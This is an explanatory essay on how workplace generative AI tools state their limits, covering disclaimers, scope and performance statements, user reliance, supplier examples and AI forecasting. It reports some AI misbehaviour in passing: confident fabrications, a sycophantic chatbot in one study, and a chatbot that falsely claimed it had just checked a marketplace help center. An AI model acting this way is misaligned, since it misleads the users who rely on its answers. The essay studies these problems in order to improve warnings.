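# Telling professional users what a generative AI tool cannot do: disclaimers, scope statements and their effect on trust and reliance

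## What is a statement of limits, and what is it supposed to change?

Software companies have built generative AI assistants into the programs people use for ordinary office and warehouse work. These assistants write answers, summaries and drafts on request, and many carry a statement of limits, which is text about what they cannot do or where they may be wrong. The statement can be as short as a line under the input box or as long as a page of terms. It is meant to help people use the tool's good answers and reject its bad ones.

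In an invented example, someone in the back office of a warehouse has a morning report due at nine. At half past eight, they ask an AI assistant how many work orders (tickets that record repairs and other jobs) the team closed yesterday. The assistant answers, "47, of which 6 were overdue". Small grey type below the answer reads, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

*Using the AI assistant*, IBM's documentation for an assistant in its Maximo maintenance software, gives "Show me all open work orders" as an example request. Leading2Lean, which runs a dispatch platform for factories, publishes a disclaimer for its chat assistant. It asks users to check part numbers, delivery dates, quantities and addresses against official records and with colleagues before they act.

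A reader can't tell from the "47" itself whether it is right, because of how the tool produces text. The tool is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of writing which sequences of words are likely, and that uses those likelihoods to build its answer piece by piece. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model rarely gets them wrong, but many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model which fits its training text well will still produce errors on such facts, even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of the first stage of training, in which it learns from that text.

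Later training does not fix the problem, because most tests developers use to grade their models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that the guesses are also specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". The result is usually called hallucination, meaning plausible generated content that its source or the facts do not support.

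Yesterday's work orders are not in any training text, so the warehouse assistant has to fetch them from the site's records. That removes one source of error, but Leading2Lean still warns of delays in updating and misread questions. If the tool counted the orders the team opened yesterday instead of the orders the team closed yesterday, the reply would look the same. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests involving things that cannot be done or do not exist, and 66% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications. In 21%, the code ran and was wrong only in what it claimed to do. The requests were designed as traps, so the figures describe what errors look like, not how often they occur in normal work.

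The person asking about the work orders is an operator, meaning someone who uses an AI tool to do their job, as opposed to the company that installed it. The setting is non-safety-critical, so a wrong output can waste time, lose money or damage a reputation but does not directly endanger anyone. One wrong count in a morning report may waste a quarter of an hour. But if operators at the site ask the assistant 200 questions a day on 250 working days, 2% of the answers are wrong, and operators accept four in five of the wrong ones, they will accept 800 errors a year. At a quarter of an hour each, those errors would waste 200 hours.

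Unchecked use of AI is common enough to matter. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure does not show how often each employee does so. They also cite one case in which Deloitte Australia apologized after AI-generated errors turned up in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

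### Four kinds of statement

The grey line under the "47" is a general disclaimer, a fixed warning that any output may be wrong. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* has a longer version. Under "Confidence isn't reliability", it warns that the model may express high confidence in incorrect answers and asks users to check important information.

A scope statement sets out which tasks a tool is for and which it is not. Microsoft published a clear one for COPILOT, a function that let Excel users call a language model from a spreadsheet. Under "When NOT to use the COPILOT function", Microsoft listed numerical calculations, and it pointed users to ordinary formulas such as SUM for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility. Microsoft has since dropped the function. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, it never left the test channels, and the cut-off for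 new formulas was September 14, 2026.

A performance statement gives the user an idea of how often a tool is wrong, or on what kind of question. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* says hallucinations are more likely with ambiguous questions, very complex or specific details, and answers that depend on recent information. The guide is written for families, but the operator would learn more from this list than from the grey line, because the warehouse question asks for specific and recent information. The list doesn't include an error rate, which some people want. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults in which one respondent wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong."

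An answer-level cue applies to one answer and can change with the next. It may be a source link, a highlighted passage or the words "I'm not sure". For instance, ChatGPT can attach links to an answer when it has searched the web. In the warehouse example, the equivalent would be a link from the "47" to the list of orders it is based on.

Real statements of limits mix these kinds. Leading2Lean's disclaimer is mostly general, but it specifically mentions part numbers and quantities. These are details where an error does harm, though the disclaimer contains no claim that the assistant gets them wrong more often than other things.

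### From the warning to the decision

A statement of limits does not change the tool's answer, so it can help only if the user notices the warning, doubts the answer, checks it, and acts on the result.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, the steps that come after noticing a warning. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against another source, and they separate attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. So when a warning does not change what people decide, the study usually cannot show which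 step failed.

People's reports that they noticed a warning are weak evidence that they did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels shown before a chat about public policy by asking participants about them afterwards. Of those shown a plain "this is AI" label, 97.8% remembered it, compared with 79.1% of those shown a fuller disclosure about the chatbot's intent to persuade. But 29.5% of the control group, who had seen no label, also reported an AI label. A label shown once before a chat is also easier to notice than a grey line that an operator has scrolled past every day for a year.

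Even an operator who reads the line may learn nothing new from it. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. An operator can also know that the tool makes mistakes without doubting the "47", which is the more useful kind of doubt. Blanchard and colleagues describe two reasons an operator might doubt a specific answer. The answer may look odd (47 closed orders on a day when half the crew was off), or the operator may know that a certain type of content, such as numbers or citations, is wrong more often. A general disclaimer gives the operator neither reason, which may help explain why its effects in their review are the weakest and most mixed. Marketing also works against the disclaimer when a company promotes its assistant as reliable or already vetted, which invites people to treat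 the output as checked.

Doubt then has to lead the user to check the output, which takes up the time the tool was meant to save. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one respondent told Kelley and colleagues. Checking also has no clear stopping point, according to Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026). A person writing something usually knows when it is done, but when checking, there may be no mistake to find, and if there is one, the person doesn't know where to look or what to look for.

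A check can fail outright when the user asks the chatbot to verify its own answer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about seller fees on an online marketplace. After a warning, the participant doubted the figures and asked the same chatbot to verify them. Its reply repeated the fees and said they came from the marketplace's help center that day, which the chatbot had no means of consulting. Only a second warning exposed this. An operator who types "are you sure?" under the "47" is running the same kind of check.

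A warning can also fail at the last step, when people doubt the tool but don't change their decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked through a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered trust and perceived objectivity slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how right people thought they had been, or on their willingness to make amends. The result may not carry over to an office, because personal advice can flatter in a way that a count of work orders cannot.

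### Why less trust is not better use

Because of that gap, we distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, meaning how dependable the operator believes the tool is. Reliance is behavior, meaning whether the output changes what the operator decides or does. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Our operator is in that position at five to nine, with no other number to use.

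Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also defines it as a behavior rather than a feeling. Underreliance is rejecting correct outputs. Researchers have studied it less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis hold that this requires the ability to tell them apart, so a person who accepts everything from a very accurate tool will do well but is only complying.

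In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. An operator accepts or rejects each one, first without a warning and then with it. The warning lowers the operator's trust in the assistant but doesn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 88 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 8 | 6 |
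| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 80% | 60% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 2% | 27% |
| Correct accept-or-reject decisions (of 100) | 88 + 2 = 90 | 66 + 4 = 70 |

The operator now makes 20 more bad decisions per hundred, although the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance, and probably on a trust questionnaire too. Before the warning, the operator accepted 96 answers, of which 88 were right, and afterwards they accepted 72, of which 66 were right. The accepted answers were no more reliable than before, with eleven in twelve right both times, because the operator rejected a quarter of the right answers they would otherwise have used and a quarter of the wrong ones.

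Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, have a way of putting numbers on this. They borrow from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong (discrimination, written d′) from how readily they accept advice of any quality (response bias). The formula is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. In the example d′ falls from 1.17 to 0.37. Had the operator become more cautious but stayed as discerning as before, cutting the accepted errors from eight to six would have cost about five right answers and not 22. Even then the total would have come to 87 correct decisions, still short of the original 90. When nine answers in ten are right, extra caution alone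 is a poor bargain.

Underreliance on this scale is plausible. Berger and colleagues analyzed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets. Four of the datasets are medical, and therefore safety-critical, and most of the tools were classifiers rather than text generators. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. But those people had their own judgment to defend, while an operator who asks for a count usually has none and may well err toward accepting the tool's answer.

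Counting correct decisions also gives every mistake equal weight, but in a workplace some mistakes matter more than others. In the example, rejecting an answer means looking the number up by hand. The warning raises the number of look-ups from 4 to 28 and prevents two more errors, so avoiding each error takes 12 extra look-ups, or 36 minutes at three minutes each. Few managers would spend that long to correct a figure in an internal morning report, but it could be worthwhile for the quantity on a large customer's order.

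## What do working tools tell their users about their limits?

An operator who has time to check only some answers needs to know which are likely to be wrong and which tasks not to use the tool for. Suppliers differ a good deal in how much of this they tell users.

### Six statements and a footer

Pricefx, which sells pricing software, has one of the fuller statements. Its *Disclaimer* describes the company's Copilot as a tool to help users "navigate the Pricefx application, explore supported data, and obtain general guidance". Pricefx forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it admits some practical limits, such as requests that time out because they cover too much data. It is much vaguer about errors, warning that responses may be "incorrect, incomplete, misleading, inconsistent, or outdated". That list covers almost every possible fault, so it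 gives a sales manager no reason to doubt one figure more than another. Users must verify all important information, but Pricefx doesn't say what to check it against. They and their employer remain "solely responsible" for judging the output and for their decisions.

Leading2Lean's disclaimer is more practical on this point because it specifies both the details to check and the records to check them against. Leading2Lean also asks users to report errors to their IT or support department. But the disclaimer doesn't rule out any particular task. It describes the chat as "not a substitute for human judgment, expertise, or responsibility", which a dispatcher could take to cover every task or none.

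The most useful account of errors comes from Relativity, which makes software for handling documents in legal cases. Its aiR for Case Strategy extracts facts from those documents and drafts witness summaries and outlines for depositions (pretrial questioning of witnesses under oath). Relativity's *Generative AI considerations in aiR for Case Strategy* warns that the tool may omit, misstate or invent an important fact, and that the number of facts it extracts can change from run to run. It also explains that the tool sends the model one document at a time, so if a memo mentions a project only by an early code name, the model cannot connect that name with the later one and may overlook the memo. A user who knows this can list the code name in the instructions.

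Relativity is less helpful on how often errors happen, saying that testing "has produced very little evidence of these behaviors" but giving no figures. An attorney who follows the advice to review the output carefully can't tell whether to expect one error in a hundred facts or one in ten thousand, and might reasonably conclude that the review is a formality.

Adverity, a data platform, concentrates on scope. Its page on AI features lists the permitted tasks for each one and adds that "only this usage is acceptable". The permitted tasks for Ask your dashboard, for example, are getting quick insights from dashboard data and asking follow-up questions about the data on a specific dashboard. The page doesn't describe kinds of error or explain how to check an answer, so an analyst who keeps to the permitted tasks still can't tell from it how far to trust a chart. Adverity wrote the page with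 Article 53 of the EU AI Act in mind, which sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, so a compliance officer is more likely to read it than an analyst.

The UK government publishes records of the algorithmic tools its departments use, and two of them concern assistants for office staff. One, Cabinet Office's *Assist*, covers a drafting tool open to about 6,500 government communicators. The tool is for brainstorming, first drafts and reviewing work, not for people outside the profession or for automated decision-making. Users are responsible for what they do with the output. Users unhappy with an answer can keep reprompting until they get a good one. This advice is sensible for tone or length, but on a question of fact it has the same weakness as asking a chatbot to check its own answer.

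*Ask Ops Chatbot*, a record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2024, describes a prototype that answers staff questions about HR policy. It gives examples of questions staff might ask, such as "What is the leave entitlement?", and of one the tool would refuse, about the weekend's football scores. The team expected users to open the guidance cited under each answer. The prototype had no user interface when the record was published, so its warnings to users were still only planned.

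Far more people will have seen the line "AI-generated content may be incorrect," which Microsoft announced in March 2024 for the bottom of each Copilot chat. In the table, "partly" means that the text mentions an element but includes nothing specific that the operator can act on.

| Tool | Intended task | Excluded tasks | Known kinds of error | What the user should do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
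| Pricefx Copilot | Yes | Yes | Partly (generic list) | Partly (verify, no source named) | Yes (user and customer) |
| Leading2Lean chat | Yes | Partly | Yes (late data, misread questions) | Yes (check named details against records) | Yes (user) |
| Relativity aiR | Partly (implied) | No | Yes (omitted, misstated and invented facts) | Yes (attorney or administrator review) | No |
| Adverity AI features | Yes | Yes (everything not listed) | No | No | No |
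| Cabinet Office Assist | Yes | Yes | Partly (bias, hallucinations) | Partly (taught in a course) | Yes (user) |
| DSIT Ask Ops | Yes | Yes | Partly (hallucinations, outdated guidance) | Yes (open the cited guidance) | Yes (user) |
| Microsoft Copilot footer | No | No | No | No | No |

The texts are weakest on kinds of error. Only two of the seven tell the operator what errors to look for, while four make the user responsible for the result, though the legal effect of this is uncertain. None gives an error rate or mentions forecasting, although users of a pricing assistant are likely to ask it about next quarter's sales. Seven texts are too few to show how common each gap is, and the sample excludes suppliers that publish nothing.

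### Where the text appears

The footer has the least content of the seven texts, but it is on screen the most. An operator who asks 20 questions a day will have it on screen for 5,000 questions over a 250-day working year. The same operator will see a first-use screen once and may never open the help page.

Suppliers put most of the detail in their help pages. Relativity, Adverity and Pricefx keep their statements in their documentation. Microsoft describes Microsoft 365 Copilot on an "application card", a separate web page that replaced its earlier transparency note in February 2026. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, a help page for an assistant that reviews contracts, has a section headed "Limitations and known failure modes", which the footer lacks. But someone halfway through a contract would have to leave the document to find it.

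*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users responsible for the correctness of the output. OpenAI's terms, for instance, require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Treude notes that suppliers rarely bring these duties into the product, and that developers may see the terms only when they create an account. If an employer set up the account, the person using the tool may never have seen them.

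The Cabinet Office uses a stronger form of first-use notice. Communicators must complete a training course before they can use Assist, and the course covers bias, hallucinations and how to check outputs for accuracy. A course can go into far more depth than a one-line disclaimer, but like other first-use notices it happens only once, perhaps months before the user gets an answer that needs checking.

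Prominence alone may not make a disclaimer effective. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study from 2026, people rated the influence of an AI disclaimer in a top banner at 3.11, against 3.12 with no disclaimer. Suppliers don't seem to have settled how visible a disclaimer should be, either. On October 31, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the Copilot Chat disclaimer would be off by default, because some users found it too distracting and others too subtle. Three days later, Microsoft revised the notice to say that the disclaimer would always be visible, and that administrators could put it in bold and link it to their organization's own AI policy. The new setting's description apparently wasn't updated to match. When Asböck tested the setting in *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat*, the description still said that users would not see the disclaimer unless someone switched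 the setting on, although the disclaimer stayed on the screen either way.

Some suppliers let customers rewrite the disclaimer. According to MicroStrategy's *Customize Strategy AI Disclaimer*, administrators of its analytics software can edit the footnote under the message box, and the new wording appears in all its AI products except one that writes database queries. Customers often know things that the supplier can't. An administrator at the warehouse could replace the general disclaimer with "Closed-order counts can run an hour behind. Check them against the work order list before reporting." That would take up about as much space and tell the operator what to doubt and where to look. An administrator could also write a weaker disclaimer than the original.

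### What design guidance asks for

Under Microsoft's own guidelines for human-AI interaction, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. A scope statement would cover the first and a performance statement the second, but the Copilot footer covers neither.

Designers struggle to describe what a generative tool can and cannot do. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that generative models show abilities nobody planned for, and that users find out what works by trial and error. Because a chat box accepts any request, nobody can list everything it does well, as a designer could for the menu items in a conventional program. Adverity's list instead sets out what users are allowed to ask, which is easier to write but gives them little information about what the tool is good at.

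Weisz and colleagues at IBM offer six principles of their own, each with four strategies, several of which concern limits. They advise designers to be upfront about how well the system performs different tasks, show the source material behind an output, point out uncertainties the system can detect, and prepare users for different outputs from the same question. They also recommend friction, meaning a deliberate pause at a key decision. Some of the tools in the table do some of this. Relativity warns that outputs can vary between runs, the Ask Ops prototype lists its sources, and Adverity's Connect Agent changes a workspace only after the user approves.

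Suppliers mostly ignore the advice about different tasks. The Ask Ops record comes closest to following it, with a remark that language models are weaker at mathematical reasoning. The team had added a calculation tool for that reason but still planned to remind staff to check their leave entitlement.

The evidence for the IBM principles is limited. Eighteen people, nearly all of them designers, looked for examples of the draft principles in nine commercial products, and two product teams then used the principles in their own work. This shows that designers can understand the principles and recognize them in real products, but not that users of such products make better decisions.

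Users seem to prefer advice on checking AI output to a general disclaimer. Kelley and colleagues asked survey respondents to highlight the helpful and unhelpful words in sample statements. Favorable marks outnumbered unfavorable ones by 1.4 to 1 for a passage with the warning that AI "can make mistakes", and by 3.9 to 1 for the advice to check and verify the information before using it. Respondents also wanted to know how to check. The researchers recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with clear advice on checking, although new users may still need the reminder.

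They also recommend telling people that the models are improving, because respondents liked phrases such as "constantly improving". Popularity is a poor guide here, because such a phrase doesn't help an operator judge the answer on the screen and, if anything, gives them a reason to check less.

Some respondents also wanted an error rate. An error rate for a whole class of questions is easier to use than a label on an individual result, because an operator can weigh it against the effort of a look-up. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of published design rules, advises that percentages and statistics usually don't help people assess a result, but this advice concerns labels on individual results, such as "87% match", which may well mean little. The collection also recommends telling people before first use about a limitation that is rare but serious, and telling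 them when a limitation no longer applies. A fixed footer can't do the latter because its wording doesn't change when the tool does.

### How the GOV.UK Chat team changed its warnings

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and other services, has published an unusually open account of its efforts to make a warning clear to users. These users are members of the public rather than operators, but a wrong answer about tax harms them in similar ways, mainly through lost time and money.

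In Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the designers say they first put a few lines of warnings on the start page and then tried a separate "before you start" page, but neither was effective enough. They moved the warnings into the chat itself, as a series of messages timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

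Testing also revealed some beliefs that a general disclaimer would not correct. Some users thought answers would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, and some were sure they would spot any inaccuracy. A person can hold either belief while accepting that AI makes mistakes. Others thought the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. An operator could similarly trust the warehouse's "47" because it comes from the site's own records.

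The designers responded by explaining hallucination in the opening messages and warning that the tool could present incorrect information confidently. They described this as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't take it for a fault specific to GOV.UK Chat. The description is accurate, but it doesn't help users decide which of the tool's answers to doubt most.

After the changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the answers could contain inaccurate information. The team reports that this was much higher than before, but it had also changed how it asked the question, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

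More than 10,000 people used GOV.UK Chat in two pilots before its launch. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. Users expected a warning about accuracy and appreciated being able to check answers at the source.

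To fit the warnings on the mobile app's smaller screen, the team condensed the three introductory messages about the technology and its inaccuracy into one, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). New users now see three screens: one on the tool's purpose and scope, one on possible mistakes, with advice to check the sources, and one on the use of conversation data. Every answer links to the guidance behind it. The team believes the shorter text is just as clear, but neither of the 2026 posts gives a new figure for how many users understood it. The messages the team describes also leave out the 90% figure. Adding it to the screen about mistakes would have taken only a few words and turned a general disclaimer into a performance statement.

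GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) then tried it on tax questions and found signs that its accuracy was below 90%, though in a much smaller sample. One answer included a suggestion to check an income threshold and a link to the correct guidance, but only after an opening line that a hurried reader could take as definitive. Like a footer, a caveat inside an answer can therefore fail if users find what they came for before they reach it.

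### Warnings that disappear with an update

A footer is fixed text that somebody wrote, but the model often generates the warnings inside its answers, and a new version may no longer produce them.

The best evidence on what working tools tell users about their limits comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and counted the answers with a medical disclaimer. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later averages combine developers whose models differ widely in how often they include disclaimers, so the evidence for a steady decline is weaker than the figures suggest.

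Comparing successive versions of one model is a better test. Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images, including 500 mammograms. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o attached disclaimers to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version to 1.7%, and the November version to none. A user would have seen the same model name throughout. The researchers couldn't determine what had changed, because developers don't publish how these features work.

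Their overall figures for images need more careful reading. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four models' rates would be about 10%.

The measured rate of disclaimers also depends heavily on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, included such advice. They sent 227 patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Their queries also differed, since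 all came from people describing undiagnosed symptoms. Even so, the two studies together suggest that models had largely stopped describing their own limits but still sent people to a doctor. The referral may be more useful to a patient than a statement of the model's limits. When an assistant counts work orders, there is no obvious equivalent to a referral unless it points the user to a record or a colleague.

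Disclaimer rates can also vary with the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested chatbots on children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its responses. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, refusals to recommend remedies clustered by date and by chatbot. The researchers concluded that the warnings had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the health complaints people asked about.

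Suppliers of workplace tools also change models. Adverity's five AI features run on at least four models, and the Cabinet Office updated its Assist record in October 2025 because the tool had moved to a newer one. After such a change, a user who has learned to look for "I'm not sure" may read its absence as confidence, when the new model simply uses the phrase less. Customers can check for this by running the same fifty or so typical questions before and after each change and counting how many answers carry a warning.

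## What does it mean to say that an AI assistant is not a predictive tool?

In a hypothetical example, staff at a depot start asking their AI assistant what will happen next week. The supplier's disclaimer doesn't mention forecasting, so the manager adds "This assistant is not a predictive tool" under the chat box. The next morning, the assistant's summary of the shift log ends with "The backlog should clear by Friday." The manager's line is little help to an operator deciding whether to book weekend staff, because "predict" can mean at least three things here.

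### Three meanings of "predict"

In one sense, every language model writes by predicting, because it gives each possible next word a probability and picks one. After "The backlog should clear by", it might give "Friday" a probability of 0.4 and "Monday" 0.2. An operator who knows this will think the manager's statement that the assistant is not a predictive tool is false.

The 0.4 is the probability of the word "Friday", not of the backlog clearing on that day. It depends on what people tend to write after such a phrase and on anything in the shift log that bears on Friday. Starting the sentence with "Ideally" would probably change the 0.4 without changing the number of open work orders.

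Planners use the word differently. To them, a predictive tool is a system built and tested to forecast a defined outcome over a defined period, with a measured error. An example would be a program that forecasts how many work orders the depot will open on each of the next seven days, and that has been off by an average of 6% over the past year. The manager presumably meant that the assistant is not such a tool, which is true.

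In everyday speech, any remark about what is likely to happen is a prediction, and the assistant made one about Friday that morning. An operator who has just read that the tool doesn't predict may decide that the remark is worthless, or conclude that it must come from the records, as a delivery date would. The second mistake is worse, because the operator would then trust the remark more than if the manager had written nothing.

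### What a tested forecast has and a remark lacks

The difference is easiest to see with the two side by side. The forecast here is invented too.

| | Tested forecast | Remark in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fewer than 20 open work orders | "The backlog" (all orders, or only overdue ones?) |
| Period | At 5 p.m. on Friday | "By Friday" (before the day starts, or before it ends?) |
| Stated probability | 90% | "Should" |
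| Track record | Scores for the past 52 Fridays | None |

Nobody can compile a track record for the remark, because it isn't clear what would count as a miss. Even if everyone agrees on what the backlog is, "should" could mean different probabilities. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the backlog clears on nine Fridays out of ten and the assistant writes "should clear" every week, the score is 0.09 if "should" means 95% and 0.18 if it means 60%.

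A score also has to be compared with a baseline. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. At the depot, a person who writes "90%" every week without looking at anything will also score 0.09, so a program with that score has added nothing. A program that gave 95% before each of the nine good Fridays and 40% before the bad one would score about 0.02. If it did that for a year, the manager could reasonably plan staffing around it.

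An assistant's prediction can still be useful if it comes with a reason. "The backlog should clear by Friday because two mechanics are back on Thursday" gives the operator a fact to check against the rota, unlike a bare "90%".

### Generative AI can forecast

Until recently, the manager could reasonably have defended the line by arguing that generative AI can't forecast. The forecaster de Neufville (2026) describes a change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, having written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

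Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI system had won the forecasting contest for the first time. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems also took second place. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

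*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal, and professionals earned the four highest individual scores, but these results do show that generative AI can forecast.

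In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on this forecasting benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so its comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable over time.

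Some of the benchmark's questions come from public data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and AI systems had caught up on these by May. These questions are the most like the depot's, since next week's work orders also continue a series of past numbers. The depot might therefore get a good forecast from an AI system built and tested for the purpose, but a manager who believes that AI can't predict won't ask for one.

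But the leading systems do much more than answer a question in a chat box. Cassi AI's system, which topped the benchmark in July, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes the reasoning to produce a final probability. Even purpose-built bots vary a lot. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals.

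General-purpose models are catching up with the specialized systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how performance drops on less traditional types of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another. A depot manager often has questions like that, for example whether Friday's backlog will still clear if two people move to the night shift.

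"Not a predictive tool" is therefore accurate as a claim about the depot's assistant, but not about generative AI in general. The assistant was not built to forecast the depot's workload, and nobody has measured how well it does so. Its underlying model may well be capable of good forecasts, but the operator has no evidence about whether the forecast on the screen is reliable.

### The case of Genie

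Even this narrower claim is hard to keep accurate, as one real tool shows. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) manages most of the state's power grid. When the owners of power lines and plants want to take equipment out of service, they send CAISO an outage request, and its staff review how the outage would affect the grid and the electricity market. Genie, a generative AI platform from the software supplier OATI, helps them do this. The work is close to the boundary of what counts as non-safety-critical, because much of it is paperwork but a bad decision could contribute to a blackout.

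In July 2025, when CAISO was still testing Genie, an OATI vice president, Abhimanyu Thakur, told the energy news outlet Latitude Media that "we're not really doing predictions here". He was speaking to a reporter rather than writing a notice for staff, and had just explained how Genie could pick out the few documents, among hundreds, that matter for a particular request. Most AI tools in the energy sector until then had forecast things like demand and prices, so people in the industry would probably have taken him to mean that Genie was not a forecasting tool.

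As a scope statement, however, the remark would have been a problem from the start. The same article describes agents (programs that use AI to carry out a task in several steps) that compare new requests with past outages "to anticipate reliability risks". Suppose an agent finds that a neighboring line overloaded the last time this line was out. Reporting that is only retrieval. If the agent adds that the same thing could happen on Tuesday, it is making a statement about the future. If it gives a 12% chance of an overload between 4 and 8 p.m. on Tuesday, using a method with a known error, it is making a forecast. Someone reviewing the request needs to know which of these they are reading, and they can't work that out from "not really doing predictions".

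OATI's own publicity added to the confusion. The company wrote that Genie "goes beyond forecasting" in *Under the Hood of CAISOs AI Outage Management Pilot*, a post thanking Latitude Media for the article. A customer could take this to mean that Genie does something other than forecasting, or that it forecasts and does other things too.

By the summer of 2026, Genie was in daily use and had more functions. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro also lists an agent that answers questions with citations, one that monitors critical outages and sends alerts about emerging reliability concerns, and autonomous agents that start work in response to events. CAISO's reviewers keep the final authority. On an undated product page, *AI for grid operators*,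 OATI promises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy", a phrase that leaves unclear how much the software does before a person steps in.

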